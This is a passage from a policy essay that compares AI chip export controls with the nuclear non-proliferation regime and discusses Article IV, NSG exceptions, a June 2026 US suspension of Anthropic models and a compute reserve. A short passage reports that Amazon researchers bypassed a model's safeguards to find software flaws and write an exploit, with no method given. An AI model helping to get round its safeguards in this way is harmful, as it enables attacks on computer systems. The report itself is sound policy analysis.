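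This looks like a return to the policy that Sullivan had abandoned. China gets a limited number of H200s, which are a generation behind Nvidia's main chips, so the United States keeps a lead, though not the largest possible one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, also gave a commercial reason. He said in a bureau statement (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", presumably because Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them.

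By November 2026 the bureau had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, which have the same processing performance as H100s. That is more than 11 times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let ordinary buyers in Poland license over three years.

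Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies, although it added some approved buyers to the list only after they had their licences. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Kessler told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections.

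Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries licensed by China came in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back import approvals, and Nvidia said it had stopped selling its licensed chips of that generation to China. By then the main obstacle was China's government, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

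The sales are hard to reconcile with a strict version of either reason. If the H200 was too dangerous for a company with military ties, taking a share of the revenue did not make it safer. If the aim was the largest possible lead, the government should have kept the chip from China regardless of the revenue. More likely, the administration weighed security and rivalry against money and market share. It still treats China more strictly than Brazil. Officials review applications to export Nvidia's newest chips to Brazil case by case, but presume refusal for China.

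### What else suppliers have traded

Washington has also traded a control for a concession from China. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own by half or more, to stop banned buyers from purchasing through subsidiaries. Two months later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the extension for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China postponed new limits on its rare earth exports, but the truce did not remove any danger the subsidiaries posed.

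The United Arab Emirates paid for access partly with investment. In its May 2025 agreement with the United States on the Abu Dhabi campus, it promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to strengthen protection against chip diversion. A safety rule would explain the promise on diversion but not the investment, since funding data centres in the United States does not prevent chips from being smuggled out of Abu Dhabi.

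Other governments can see from these trades that American officials will accept some of the risk they warn about if they get enough in return. The trades don't show that the original controls had no security value, because governments trade away things they value, and China's rare earths matter to American weapons makers.

### How rivalry entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their rivalry largely out of nuclear export control for about twenty years. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017) quotes a participant's recollection of an understanding with the Soviets "that we would keep our politics out of the NSG". Each superpower also policed its own side. The United States watched West Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, while the Soviet Union watched East Germany and Cuba. When officials in Ukraine shipped heavy water in quantities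 just under the 1,000-kilogram threshold for controls, the Soviet government cracked down on them. Suppliers who really feared the spread of the bomb would behave this way, since an ally's bomb would also be a danger.

This restraint weakened after the Cold War. In 1992 the group forbade reactor sales to any state, other than the recognised nuclear powers, that did not allow inspections of all its nuclear activities. Russia went ahead with reactors for India anyway, saying it had agreed to the sale in 1988, but never produced the contract the United States asked to see.

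The United States then sought an exception for India itself. American officials first considered criteria that any state in India's position could have met. But the United States, France and Russia, all of which hoped to sell India reactors, insisted on an exception for India alone. They got it in 2008, after the United States pressed the members that objected. The American company Westinghouse later negotiated a deal for six reactors that might have been worth more than $20 billion. Some in Washington said openly that the wider aim was to offset Chinese power.

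China responded by selling more reactors to its own ally, Pakistan. Like Russia, it claimed that an earlier agreement covered them and offered no proof. It also blocked India's membership, and some participants and Indian diplomats thought rivalry with India was the reason.

Once powerful members had bent the rule for strategic and commercial reasons, others could cite the precedent and do the same. But Hibbs also found that officials were broadly confident no member would knowingly supply a weapons programme. The rivalry did more damage to equal treatment than to the group's main purpose.

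The group also had a partial safeguard that American chip policy lacks, because its decisions needed consensus. Members with few nuclear exports, such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, could resist exceptions on principle, and they gave way in 2008 only after the United States persuaded them. Foreign governments have no vote on American chip licences. The main resistance to the H200 sales has come from Congress, whose members are concerned with American security rather than fairness to countries such as Brazil.

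### How people judge a rule-maker's motives

Experiments suggest that people respond to motive as well as outcome. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), by the economists Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, describes one in which a proposer suggested how to divide ten points and a responder could accept or leave both with nothing. When the proposer could have offered an equal split instead, 44% of responders rejected an offer of two points. When the only alternative was to offer nothing, 9% did. The same offer looked greedy only when the proposer had passed up a fairer one.

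A government denied chips can reason in the same way. A national cap looks like an attempt to hold the country back if the supplier could have inspected data centres instead, and more like caution if inspection was impossible. However, the players were students with small sums at stake, and a government that depends on a supplier has too much to lose by rejecting an offer out of resentment.

Suspicion can also be unfair to the supplier. In 1986 the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues described a nuclear arms reduction plan to American pedestrians. Of those told that it came from President Reagan, 90% thought it fair or favourable to the United States, compared with 44% of those told that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Some governments might therefore distrust an American chip rule even if the officials who wrote it cared only about safety.

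Governments have occasionally stopped complying with a security measure because they thought its sponsors were acting in bad faith. In 1992 the UN imposed sanctions on Libya to make it hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya offered to send them to a neutral country for trial, but the United States and Britain refused. Ian Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005) describes how Libya used this refusal to argue that the sponsors did not really want a fair trial. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that from September its members would ignore the UN's flight ban unless the two governments accepted the offer. They accepted in August. Many African leaders had friendly relations with Libya and may have wanted an excuse, but a change in the sponsors' conduct satisfied them.

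None of this research concerns chip controls, and UN votes are a poor substitute because they don't show why a government voted as it did. Researchers could describe the same licence requirement to officials in Brazil and Malaysia, changing only the stated reason and whether the supplier took a share of sales to China. The difference in their answers would show how much motive matters to them.

Governments will probably react differently to the suppliers' mixed motives. Japan fears China too, so it may accept a rule that serves both safety and rivalry. Thailand can support the fight against smuggling without caring who leads in AI. Brazil has the most reason to object, because it has seen no public evidence of smuggling on its territory and its companies compete with exempt American ones.

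### Can a self-interested rule be right?

Defenders of the controls can say that nearly every law is passed for mixed motives. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it hoped to sell substitutes. The 1987 Montreal Protocol still protected everyone. If a licence requirement keeps chips from someone who would use them to design a pathogen, it protects Brazilians whether officials wrote it for their safety or to support Nvidia's share price.

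This is true, but the protocol also limited the countries where the producers were based, so DuPont's interest did not exempt it from the rule. The chip controls contain several provisions that safety does not explain. The United States could stop taking a share of revenue, or stop tying China's purchases to American ones, without making anyone less safe. It could also let a Brazilian company qualify for the exemption that American companies get, if it filed the same reports. Keeping chips from smugglers does not justify provisions like these.

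A supplier's motive matters more when outsiders have to take its word for the danger. Anyone could check the science behind the ozone limits. But when the US government calls a country a diversion risk without publishing its evidence, that country's government has to decide whether to believe an official whose own country profits from the restriction. The official may be right, but the excluded country could reasonably ask for an assessment from someone with no stake in the outcome, just as a company that lost a lawsuit could ask for another judge if the first owned shares in its opponent.

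The supplier's interests also affect how officials will use their discretion over licensing. A government that has watched Washington bargain over the H200 has reason to expect that future decisions will depend partly on what it can offer in return, even if the rule is sound.

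## Did the nuclear bargain win acceptance, and does it carry over to AI?

A written promise of access would reduce American officials' discretion over chip licences. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave states without nuclear weapons such a promise, and several proposals for an AI bargain borrow from it. Supporters of these proposals usually assume that the promise helped persuade states to join the treaty and that delivering on it kept those states willing to follow the rules. There is fairly good evidence for the first assumption, but the second is much harder to show.

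### What Article IV promises

Article IV protects a right to civilian nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but it doesn't oblige any supplier to sell a particular item. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes how governments interpret it. The United States has argued that a supplier may first judge whether a sale fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. France has argued that the right covers only non-sensitive technology, though it conceded that the suppliers' rules on such technology might be too strict. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement claim a right of access to training, research and materials without discrimination.

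The treaty's wording doesn't fully support any of these readings. The right is subject to the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons, which supports the American reading, but the text makes no exception for sensitive technology, which weakens the French one. The phrase "without discrimination" appears in the paragraph on using nuclear energy, not the one on exchange, so it only weakly supports a claim to equal treatment by sellers.

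Non-aligned states wanted nuclear technology before they wanted a treaty. According to Futter and Samuel (2023), in *Accommodating Nutopia*, Asian and African governments meeting at Bandung in 1955 called for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to be created quickly, and their final statement did not mention non-proliferation. Futter and Samuel credit Article IV of the NPT to proposals that Nigeria, Italy and Mexico made late in the negotiations.

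The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 included only a right to take part in exchanging information. Mexico wanted the advanced states to accept a duty to help. The 1968 text partly met this demand by adding equipment and materials to the exchange, along with a provision that states able to help "shall also co-operate" in doing so. Futter and Samuel think the superpowers accepted this because China's first nuclear test, in 1964, had made them anxious to act quickly to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

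### How suppliers tightened the terms

For the treaty's first two decades, its members had stricter inspection obligations than outsiders did. A member without nuclear weapons had to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. The Zangger Committee's rules, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), required a buyer outside the treaty to accept inspection only of its imports and the nuclear material it made with them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) later changed these terms several times.

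| Year | Buyer inside the treaty | Buyer outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Must accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities | Must accept inspection of its imports and the material made with them |
| 1992 | No change | Must accept inspection of all its nuclear activities |
| 2008 | No change | No change, except that India need open only the civilian facilities it lists |
| 2011 | Must accept wider inspections to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology | Cannot buy enrichment or reprocessing technology |

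The wider inspections come from the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA drew up in 1997 after Iraq and North Korea had hidden weapons programmes from it. The protocol helps inspectors look for undeclared activities. Argentina and Brazil refused to sign, and the NSG accepted their joint inspection agency as a substitute. The suppliers had good reason to tighten the rules, since the older inspections had missed Iraq's programme. But states that joined the treaty in 1970 had not agreed to this condition, and most had no vote on it.

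The exemption for India went against the Article IV bargain by giving India the trade that the treaty offers to states that have given up nuclear weapons, which India had never done. Hibbs writes that the decision broke the link between the suppliers' rules and the NPT. Batool reports in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* that supporters argued it brought more of India's civilian plants under inspection. The added inspections were a real gain, but governments that had signed the treaty could see that India had done well by refusing to sign.

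Batool, a Pakistani analyst, wants the NSG to judge every applicant by the same technical criteria. She acknowledges that Pakistan's past illicit transfers of nuclear technology still affect how some members see the country. Hibbs reports that, since 2008, some members have favoured a formal commitment to Article IV in the group's rules.

### What states received

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the main way poorer countries receive help under Article IV. It trains staff and buys equipment for cancer treatment, crop breeding, pest control and the study of water supplies. In the early 2020s, its central fund received roughly €90 million a year in voluntary contributions. The agency spent considerably more than this on inspections. The programme served about 150 countries and territories, so the fund averaged around €600,000 for each. That amount is useful to a hospital that needs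 a radiotherapy machine, but a nuclear power station costs thousands of times as much.

Only about thirty countries generate nuclear power. If export controls had kept many others from doing so, that would be strong evidence that suppliers had broken their promise. The NSG's members say they have refused few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states whose nuclear programmes inspectors could not check. Outsiders cannot verify this, because the group does not publish figures on its members' licences.

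Independent research supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Maletta and colleagues cite four studies of why civilian nuclear power programmes succeed or fail, one covering 166 countries. The main explanations in these studies are domestic politics, economics and shocks such as nuclear accidents. Export controls get little attention, so the studies do not show that controls had no effect. Still, a country that could not finance a reactor would not have got one under looser controls either.

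### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Giving more help might have defeated the treaty's purpose. In "Spreading Temptation" (*International Security*, 2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that civilian projects train scientists and provide materials, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a government that later feels threatened.

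In "Talking Peace, Making Weapons" (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own assistance to countries. Using data from 1972 onwards, they found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes mining uranium, making fuel and dealing with spent fuel, so the finding is not a reason to withhold nuclear technology for cancer treatment.

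By most counts, fewer than twenty states have ever seriously pursued the bomb, so a few cases can have a large effect on the results of both studies. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, argues that the danger comes mainly from sensitive assistance, such as weapon designs or uranium enrichment plants, and that ordinary civilian cooperation adds little.

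Nicholas Miller found in "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (*International Security*, 2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. These programmes give a country more technical capacity, but they also attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and leave the country with more to lose from sanctions.

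These scholars disagree about ordinary reactors much more than about enrichment. A supplier could therefore share medical equipment widely and withhold enrichment plants without taking sides in most of the dispute.

### Whether the promise attracted members

A more recent treaty is the best evidence that states want such a promise before they join. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. Its preamble says that nothing in the treaty affects the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Futter and Samuel compared the drafts and found that negotiators added this sentence during drafting. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and the Philippines had asked for such wording, and South Africa wanted no obligations beyond those in the NPT. Several states also refused to make the Additional Protocol the standard for inspections.

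Futter and Samuel conclude that the ban treaty could not have attracted enough support without the guarantee. Many campaigners against nuclear weapons also oppose nuclear power, so they would have preferred to leave the guarantee out. But in the statements Futter and Samuel quote, governments ask for it without threatening to stay out of the treaty, and no government opposed it. Their conclusion therefore rests on a reasonable guess about how many governments would have refused to sign.

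The ban treaty's guarantee is also much weaker than Article IV. It protects a right that states already had and does not oblige anyone to share anything. Its popularity suggests that many governments value protection against interference even when no help comes with it.

Article IV was not enough to persuade everyone. India refused to join the NPT, while Argentina stayed out until 1995 and Brazil until 1998. Both joined after returning to civilian rule and agreeing to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Many other states had no plans for a bomb and gave up little by joining. Nye has argued that some of them joined mainly so that their neighbours would go without one.

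The treaties on biological and chemical weapons also promise peaceful exchange, so they allow a rough comparison with the nuclear bargain. Under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members also may not maintain restrictions on chemical trade among themselves that are incompatible with the convention, and must review their trade rules to make them consistent with it.

All three treaties have close to 190 members or more, but the help they provide varies widely. The biological convention has only a few support staff and no assistance programme comparable to the IAEA's. Governments evidently joined it, and stayed, without receiving much. The clause on peaceful exchange may have helped, but so may the fact that most governments don't want their neighbours to have biological weapons.

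### Whether keeping the promise preserved acceptance

Non-aligned governments have complained for decades that suppliers don't honour Article IV, but North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, in 2003. The United States had agreed in 1994 to arrange two power reactors for North Korea in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, and the consortium in charge never finished them. But North Korea had also been working secretly on enrichment, so the unfinished reactors explain its withdrawal only partly, at most.

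Dissatisfied states have more often stayed in the treaty and refused new obligations. Futter and Samuel list Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela among those that reject the Additional Protocol until other states honour Article IV and the disarmament article, Article VI. Maletta and colleagues count 142 states with the protocol in force, so few states refuse, but two that do have substantial nuclear industries. Such refusals could do more damage to a compute club, which would have to revise its limits every year or two as chips and training methods improved. States that felt cheated by the first agreement could refuse every later revision.

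Observers often cite recent NPT review conferences as evidence that the nuclear bargain is collapsing. In May 2026, diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on a final document after four weeks of talks, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

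BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* interprets the review conference's failure as a sign that governments no longer treat disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses as parts of one agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also identifies Iran as the main cause but suggests that another dispute, such as the one over North Korea, might have had the same effect.

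These failures are a poor measure of acceptance, because under consensus rules a few states can block a document that nearly everyone else supports. Members expressed general support for the treaty throughout the 2026 conference. They still disagree about peaceful uses, as Khotcholava (2026) notes in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, but that dispute caused none of the three recent failures. It didn't cause the 1990 failure either, which MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* attributes to disagreement over disarmament, a stalled test ban and the lack of guarantees against nuclear attack.

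Iran's complaint is relevant to Article IV. A state has less reason to accept inspections if another country may bomb the plants that inspectors visit. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, so the attacks don't show what a compliant state should expect.

The ban treaty's members, by contrast, ended their first review conference with a joint declaration (Nippon.com, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They could agree more easily because no nuclear-armed state belongs to that treaty.

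### Why a promise of compute would cost more

Suppliers could leave Article IV vague because most countries never asked for a reactor. Almost every country has some use for AI, and its banks and hospitals may fall behind without enough compute. A promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of chips would therefore lead to disputes over quantity and price almost immediately. Filling the AI Diffusion Rule's default quota would have cost one country about $1.25 billion, more than the IAEA's technical cooperation fund would spend on all countries combined over a decade.

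The clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model. Suppliers could promise not to restrict sales between members unless the restriction served the agreement's purpose. This promise would cost them little public money, and a company in Brazil could buy chips with its own money. It would do much less for Malawi, which needs help paying for compute.

The greater need for AI would also make the promise more valuable. A government that could do without reactors had little reason to accept strict inspections to get them, but it might accept demanding terms to get chips. This could help a compute club recruit members quickly, though their agreement would be weaker evidence that they thought the terms were fair.

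### Why peaceful use is harder to define

Inspectors can check a promise of peaceful nuclear use partly by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need around 90%. A given level of enrichment is as dangerous today as it was in 1970. The line between civilian and military use is still rough, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either, and reaching 5% takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%.

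Governments have not agreed on an equivalent for AI. The usual candidate is the number of operations used to train a model, but a fixed limit allows more dangerous models as methods improve, and it is a poor guide to how a finished model is used. Under a clause modelled on Article IV, a supplier could claim that a Brazilian data centre was not peaceful, and Brazil might have no accepted test to prove otherwise. Its right to chips would then depend on the supplier's opinion, much as it does under export licensing.

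The studies of nuclear assistance suggest that suppliers can reduce the problem by sharing the useful product and withholding the means of making something dangerous. For example, a supplier can give a hospital a radiotherapy machine without giving the country's government an enrichment plant. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to let the hospital use a finished model over the internet. This is a weaker offer, though, because the supplier could cut off access to the model after a political dispute, which it could not do with a radiotherapy machine.

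### What would correspond to disarmament

States without nuclear weapons accepted the unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because Article VI promised to make it less unequal. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the parties must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament, not just pursue them. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has around 12,000 now, but the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals.

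IPS quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying in 2026 that the nuclear powers are wrong to assume others will keep their non-proliferation promises regardless. Futter and Samuel think many developing states see access to technology as the more realistic part of the bargain. Both could be right if access helped bring states into the treaty and slow disarmament later made them resent it.

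Supplier states' own hospitals and banks use AI chips, so an AI agreement could not sensibly require those states to scrap them. It would have to limit the activity they cite as their reason for denying chips to others. If a supplier says that frontier training endangers everyone, it could accept the same limits on its own developers, as the draft superintelligence treaty would require. If it cites the military use of AI, it could accept limits on its own armed forces.

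Powerful states sometimes accept the same limits as other states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023. But it no longer had much military use for them, and it expects AI to become more useful. A supplier that withholds chips to keep its lead cannot offer anything equivalent to disarmament, because giving up that lead would defeat the purpose of withholding them.

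Excluded states would also need to know whether the supplier was keeping its side of the agreement. The NPT requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, but not in the nuclear powers. If an AI agreement copied that arrangement, Brazil would have to open its data centres to inspection and trust the United States to restrain itself.

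## Could suppliers keep a promise of access?

Brazil would also have to trust the United States to keep supplying it with compute. States will accept limits in exchange for compute only if they believe the supply will continue, and in 2026 even close American allies had reason to doubt that it would.

### The commitment problem

Suppose Brazil agrees to give up plans for its own frontier models, and the United States promises it compute in return. Brazil makes its sacrifice at the start. Its engineers emigrate or change fields, and its banks and hospitals build their software around American models. After ten years, restarting the programme would be slow and expensive. The United States, meanwhile, supplies the compute gradually and can stop at any time. A later president who dislikes Brazil's trade policy could threaten to cut off access, knowing that Brazil has no alternative. Political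 scientists call this a commitment problem, because both sides would gain from the deal but one of them cannot bind itself to keep it.

A state will be more willing to sign an access deal if it keeps a fallback, because it then needs less trust that access will last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lasting access is worth 100 to Brazil, its own weaker programme is worth 60, and losing access after abandoning that programme would leave it with 10. If p is the chance that access lasts, the deal is worth 100p + 10(1 − p), which is more than 60 only when p is above about 56%. If Brazil keeps enough chips and engineers that a cut-off would leave it with 40, p only has to be above about 33%.

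A long-term agreement to supply India with nuclear fuel did not stop the United States from changing its terms. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai. India's later nuclear test gave it a serious reason to change those terms, and in 1978 Congress passed a law against nuclear exports to states that did not open all their nuclear activities to inspection. India replied that the 1963 agreement still held. The dispute ended in 1982, when the two governments arranged for France to supply the fuel.

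### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

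Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could easily get elsewhere.

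Allies lost service along with everyone else. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of the offer, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026). Customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound the developer, so renting from a second cloud company would not have helped them.

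The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the dangers of frontier AI, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He and the other leaders discussed giving access to "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners, all of them American, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. By then the company had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

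The episode did less harm than the headlines suggested. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so few hospitals are likely to have depended on it. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He may well be right, but a hospital manager in Lyon cannot rely on good intentions when making plans. A supplier would also least want to be bound by a promise when there was a real security worry.

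The order was also hard to foresee. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. A foreign customer who read the rules carefully on 11 June would have concluded that their access was safe.

Commercial interest did not protect foreign customers either. Anthropic wanted to keep them, but the government made the decision. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, thinks the damage will be hard to undo because the United States must now persuade others that it is a reliable supplier.

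### Guarantees for dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August 2026, conclude that states without frontier developers should make sure they can cope with losing access. They use Britain as an example. It can pay for chips, engineers and a good testing institute, but it can't buy the certainty that American models will stay available. They consider its remaining exposure chiefly diplomatic, and want governments to negotiate assurances like those that countries seek for energy supplies:

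- published criteria for restricting access;
- consultation before a restriction takes effect;
- exemptions for allies;
- remedies for a state that loses access anyway.

They also want contracts to include notice periods where customers can negotiate them, and they want suppliers to keep serving allied cyber defenders and operators of essential services even when cutting off everyone else.

Published criteria would have required the Commerce Department to explain in June which danger justified its order. Consultation might have revealed that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. Exemptions for allies would have spared Britain, but they would help Brazil only if states could also earn exemptions by their conduct. Remedies are the hardest to arrange, because a Brazilian ministry would struggle to win a lawsuit over an American national security decision, and compensation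 two years later would not help a hospital that needed the model that week.

### Making access harder to withdraw

Governments could write the assurances into a treaty. Breaking them would then do more political damage, but suppliers would insist on a security exception, and most treaties let a party leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. Woodward and Rogoyski think satellite navigation shows how little assurances are worth, even between allies. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly out of distrust and partly because it wanted the industry and the jobs.

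Chips in the recipient's territory are more dependable, because the supplier cannot easily take them back. They are most useful with a model that anyone can download. Moonshot, which announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips, so a site with 2,000 chips could run about 30 copies. British and American government testers found that K3 broke through an entire simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. K3 was therefore a usable fallback, though weaker than the closed models for a country that wants to test its own defences.

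The recipient would still need new chips every few years and spare parts in between. But it would no longer depend on the supplier's goodwill from day to day, unless the chips needed regular permission to run.

Having several suppliers also helps. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two, preferably under different governments, plus an open model stored on the country's own machines. For now this works better for models than for chips, since China has few chips to spare. Suppliers may also forbid buyers from using a rival. The Emirati company G42 had to remove its Huawei equipment to get American chips. A supplier that demands exclusivity makes its own promise harder to believe, because the buyer has no alternative if the supplier breaks it. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open models, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping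 copies and not relying on a hosted service.

All these arrangements make it harder for the supplier to punish a state that breaks its word. O'Keefe favors sharing only what suppliers can switch off so that they keep this ability. An outside body that decided whether a state had broken its word could protect both sides, and nuclear governments have built something close to this.

### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

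The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years, and stores it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The reserve is for countries whose usual supplier cuts them off. The idea is that a government sure of getting fuel has less reason to build its own enrichment plant.

The IAEA releases fuel only if the country meets five conditions:

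1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to its power station.
2. It cannot get fuel from the market, another state or any other source.
3. The agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material.
4. The agency's board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.
5. It has an agreement that opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection.

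The country must also pay the full cost of restocking the bank, use the fuel only in a power reactor, and get the agency's consent before enriching it further or passing it on. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the board informed. A supplier that has cut off a country therefore has no vote on whether the bank supplies that country, though a hostile majority on the board could keep a safeguards question open.

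Developing countries distrusted the idea because some early versions would have made recipients give up enrichment. They suspected that rich states wanted to make a temporary dependence permanent. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, the drafters responded by stating in the final plan that using the bank would not require a country to give up its right to develop its own fuel production. The board approved the plan in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. A year earlier, eight members had voted against a similar reserve in Russia, so the assurance may have won some of them over, although the board's membership had also changed. Iran, which would have been excluded because of doubts about its programme, called the bank "a new problem", Fox News reported.

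The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant storing the fuel, nobody had asked for any since the bank opened in December 2019. Its designers hoped it would go unused, since they meant it as a last resort. The lack of requests also means nobody knows whether the IAEA would release fuel to a country that a great power wanted to punish.

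A compute reserve would have to work differently from a uranium reserve, because idle chips lose much of their value within a few years, while uranium keeps for decades. It would also have to respond faster, since a hospital that loses its AI model needs another within days, whereas a reactor operator usually has months to find new fuel. The reserve would therefore have to run all the time, renting out its capacity cheaply and giving priority to any state that a supplier had cut off. It would need chips that the United States had agreed in advance not to recall, and inspectors who could confirm that a state had kept its commitments, which no agency yet does for AI.

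### What a modest offer would cost

Suppose the suppliers gave 2,000 chips to each of 70 poor states, slightly fewer states than can borrow from the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. The table uses double that amount to include buildings and power supply.

| | At $30,000 a chip | At $50,000 a chip |
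|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips for one state | $60 million | $100 million |
| The same, with buildings and power | $120 million | $200 million |
| All 70 states | $8.4 billion | $14 billion |

Doubling may be too generous, because the cluster price may already include some of the buildings. Still, the result for one state fits Woodward and Rogoyski's own estimate that a national system for running models costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

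Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. The whole offer would cost between 1.1% and 1.9% of that.

The offer would be useful without making the recipient a rival. Under the assumptions used earlier for 50,000 H100s, 2,000 could answer about one ordinary request a day from everyone in Malawi, or run about 49,000 office agents. South Korea's SK Telecom trained its national model on fewer than 2,000 chips. The chips would draw about three megawatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would be a minor expense of $2 million to $3 million a year, but Malawi would have to supply it without interruption.

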